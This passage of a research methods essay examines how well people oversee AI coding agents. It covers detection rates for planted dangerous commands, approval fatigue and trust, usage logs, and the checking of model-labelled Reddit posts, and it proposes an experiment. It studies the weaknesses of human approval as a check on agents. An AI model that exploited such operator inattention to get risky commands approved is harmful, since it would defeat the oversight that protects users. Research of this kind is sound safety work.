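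If researchers repeated the study many times, recruiting testers the same way, about 95% of the intervals calculated like this would contain the true rate for such testers. With more than 1,000 people, chance differences in who took part have little effect on the estimate.

The interval of 11.5% to 15.6% doesn't account for differences between paid testers and operators who own the code, or for the possibility that a test environment makes people careless. It also leaves out uncertainty from the choice of commands. If some dangerous commands are much easier to spot than others, a new set could give a rate well outside the interval. These uncertainties are probably larger than the one the interval measures.

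Even this interval can't be calculated for the 5% detection rate late in sessions, because Anthropic doesn't say how many testers got that far. If 100 did, the interval would be roughly 2% to 11%.

Intervals are also too narrow if researchers treat repeated decisions by the same person as independent. In HAT-Lab, 303 people did 909 tasks, and someone who misses one attack may be more likely to miss the next. If the correlation between a person's results were 0.3, the 909 tasks would provide about as much information as 568 tasks done by different people. Yan's analysis accounted for these repeated decisions.

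Testing many factors raises the chance of a false positive. Li and colleagues tested whether each of ten factors predicted who noticed an attack. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level. After a standard correction (the Holm method), education and two ratings of the agent's work remain significant predictors, but age and past problems with AI do not.

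### Usage data

Usage data are records that software makes as people work. Researchers choose which events to count, such as approvals or interruptions, whether to count them per user, per session or per action, and which records to include. These data do not rely on people's memory or on artificial tasks, but a click looks the same in the log whether the operator studied the command or was not paying attention. A long pause before the click could mean that the operator was reading carefully or was away from the screen.

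Trends in usage data can be misleading. Anthropic says that the share of active command-line users with a handwritten rule allowing shell commands is growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. This may be because people are becoming more permissive, but a rule stays in the settings file until someone deletes it, so the share can also grow because users have had more time to write one.

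When users aren't randomly assigned to groups, it is hard to tell what caused a difference between them. Anthropic reports that, on its Team and Enterprise plans, people who use automated review submit about 25% more sets of code changes than those who don't. Automated review may save them time, or busy developers may be more likely to choose it. Offering it to randomly chosen teams a month before the others would help separate these explanations.

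Researchers often have a model read the sessions, since nobody could read thousands of them. Anthropic did this to score harm in real sessions, but its account doesn't report how well the scores matched people's judgements.

### Checking a model's labels against people's

Ma and colleagues did report such a check. They searched Reddit for OpenClaw and its earlier names and found 1,100,308 posts and comments. A model screened these for first-person accounts and kept 187,479. A second round of labelling rechecked relevance and recorded what each post was about, leaving 73,093 posts for the main analysis.

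To test the screening, the researchers compared the model's decisions with people's on 50 posts. The published scores are consistent with these counts:

| | Model kept it | Model rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| First-person account | 18 | 5 |
| Other post | 2 | 25 |

*Precision* is the share of kept posts that belonged there: 18 of 20, or 0.900. *Recall* is the share of first-person accounts that the model found: 18 of 23, or 0.783. The F1 score combines them in a way that stays low if either is low:

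F1 = 2 × 0.900 × 0.783 ÷ (0.900 + 0.783) = 0.837

These scores are rough because the sample has so few posts. Even if it had been random, the 95% interval for recall would run from about 58% to 90%.

The posts in the table weren't a random sample, which particularly affects precision. Almost half of them were first-person accounts, which were probably much rarer on Reddit as a whole. If only 136 in every 1,000 posts were first-person accounts, the model would keep 106 of them along with 64 other posts at the same error rates, and precision would fall to 62%. These figures are illustrative, but they match the 17% of posts that the model kept. The second round presumably removed many of the mistakes.

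For the second round, six people working in pairs checked the model's labels on 400 posts. Partners recorded their decisions separately before discussing them. They agreed 82% of the time on which part of the agent a post concerned. Two people choosing labels at random, but using each one as often as these coders did, would have agreed about 11% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved, was therefore (0.82 − 0.11) ÷ (1 − 0.11), or about 0.80.

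The kappa of 0.80, normally a sign of strong agreement, may be inflated here because everyone could see the model's label before deciding and accepted it by leaving the box blank. Two people who both accepted the model's label counted as agreeing, even if neither would have chosen it on their own. The researchers had also used the same 400 posts to develop their definitions, so the check doesn't show how well the model labelled new posts.

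Agreement was weaker on rare labels. The model's labels for outcomes matched people's 96.1% of the time, but the macro-F1, which gives rare and common categories equal weight, was only 0.604. For the values at stake, agreement was 94.3% and macro-F1 was 0.635. For example, if 95 posts were about cost and 5 about risk, a model that labelled all 100 "cost" would be right 95% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be about 0.49 because it would miss every post about risk.

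Part of the low score came from the calculation, which counted different wordings of a person's correction as different labels. But the sample had no agreed example of 6 of the 21 values, including accountability and informed consent, so it couldn't be used to test whether the model recognised them.

Ma and colleagues couldn't link posts to the people who wrote them, so even with better labels, one angry user who posted 50 times would count as much as 50 people who posted once. Forum posts are good for discovering problems that researchers hadn't thought to ask about, but they are poor evidence of how common those problems are among users.

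### Comparing what people say with what they do

In a survey, 47.7% of practitioners said they read requests carefully. In a separate test, 13.6% of Anthropic's testers blocked a single planted dangerous command. The difference doesn't show that people exaggerate, because the survey respondents were describing their habits, while the test measured how a different group responded to one command.

Both figures could be accurate, because someone can read a command carefully without recognising what it does. If 47.7% of the testers read carefully and caught 25% of the dangerous commands, while the rest caught 3%, the overall rate would be 13.5%. Alternatively, most people who say they read carefully may not do so. Finding out would require both measurements from the same people.

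Researchers could ask testers how carefully they usually read requests, mixing that question with unrelated ones to hide its purpose, and then plant a command a week later. Eye-tracking could show how long each tester looked at the command. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study of code review that found a gap between what reviewers said they intended to do and what they did. Eye-tracking has limits, though, since someone can look at a command for ten seconds without understanding it.

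### Measuring emotion

Most studies of agents measure emotion after the event, if at all. In HAT-Lab, participants rated how stressed they had been during each task on a five-point scale. Those who reported more stress noticed attacks about as often as those who reported less (8.2% and 8.4%). This doesn't show that stress is harmless, because a single rating for the whole task can't distinguish someone who was tense throughout from someone who panicked only while deciding whether to trust a result.

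Memory can also change what operators report. An operator may approve a deletion calmly, discover that it removed the wrong folder, and later recall having felt uneasy. Research on regret is especially vulnerable to this because people look back on the decision knowing how it turned out.

Ma and colleagues gave about 4,200 posts the same label for feelings, which covered frustration, anxiety, delight and relief, so a count of these posts can't show whether users were more often afraid or annoyed. Each post could also have only one outcome, so if someone was furious about a bill, the model had to label either the feeling or the cost.

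Researchers can record physical signals such as sweating while a person decides, as in the gambling experiment that Lee and See describe. These signals show that the person is aroused, but not whether they feel fear, irritation or excitement. Researchers could also ask people to rate their feelings with one tap straight after a decision, but in a study of interruptions this would add another one, and it may remind people to be careful. Asking only a random half of the participants would show how much the question changes their behaviour.

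### An experiment to separate fatigue from trust

Operators may approve a dangerous command because they have answered too many approval requests, or because the agent has been reliable so far. These two causes usually occur together in ordinary use, since someone who has answered hundreds of requests has often also watched the agent succeed hundreds of times.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues that asking more often can make people less safe, because each request uses up some of their attention. To test how much of such an effect is due to fatigue, researchers could vary the number of requests and the agent's reliability independently:

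1. Randomly assign people to receive 10 or 100 harmless requests during an hour's work. Separately, randomly assign them to an agent that visibly fails 5% or 30% of its tasks.
2. Give the people with fewer requests other work between them, so that everyone is busy for the same time.
3. Then give everyone the same ten requests, one of which displays a dangerous command that can't run. Include a harmless command that looks alarming, to measure wrongful refusals.
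4. Afterwards, ask how tired people felt and how far they trusted the agent. Asking earlier might make them suspicious.
5. Offer everyone the chance to turn requests off for a final task.

The test in the third step has to be the same for everyone because rare targets are easier to miss. If the researchers hid one dangerous command among 10 requests for some people and among 100 for others, they couldn't tell whether fatigue or rarity had caused any difference in how often people missed it.

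The invented detection rates below show what each explanation predicts:

| Group | If only fatigue matters | If only trust matters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 requests, unreliable agent | 17% | 17% |
| 100 requests, unreliable agent | 10% | 17% |
| 10 requests, reliable agent | 17% | 10% |
| 100 requests, reliable agent | 10% | 10% |

A study of about 740 people, with 185 in each of four groups, would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 10% caused by either factor. Fatigue might also do more damage when the agent is reliable. Detecting a difference of seven percentage points between fatigue's effect with a reliable agent and its effect with a less reliable one would take about four times as many people.

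The results would still need careful interpretation, because an unreliable agent might annoy people or teach them what its mistakes look like, as well as lower their trust. The trust and tiredness ratings would help to check this, although researchers can't assign those feelings at random. An hour in a test environment also can't reproduce months of working with the same agent. If request frequency had a clear effect, the next step would be to vary it in people's own work, with planted commands that the software would never run.
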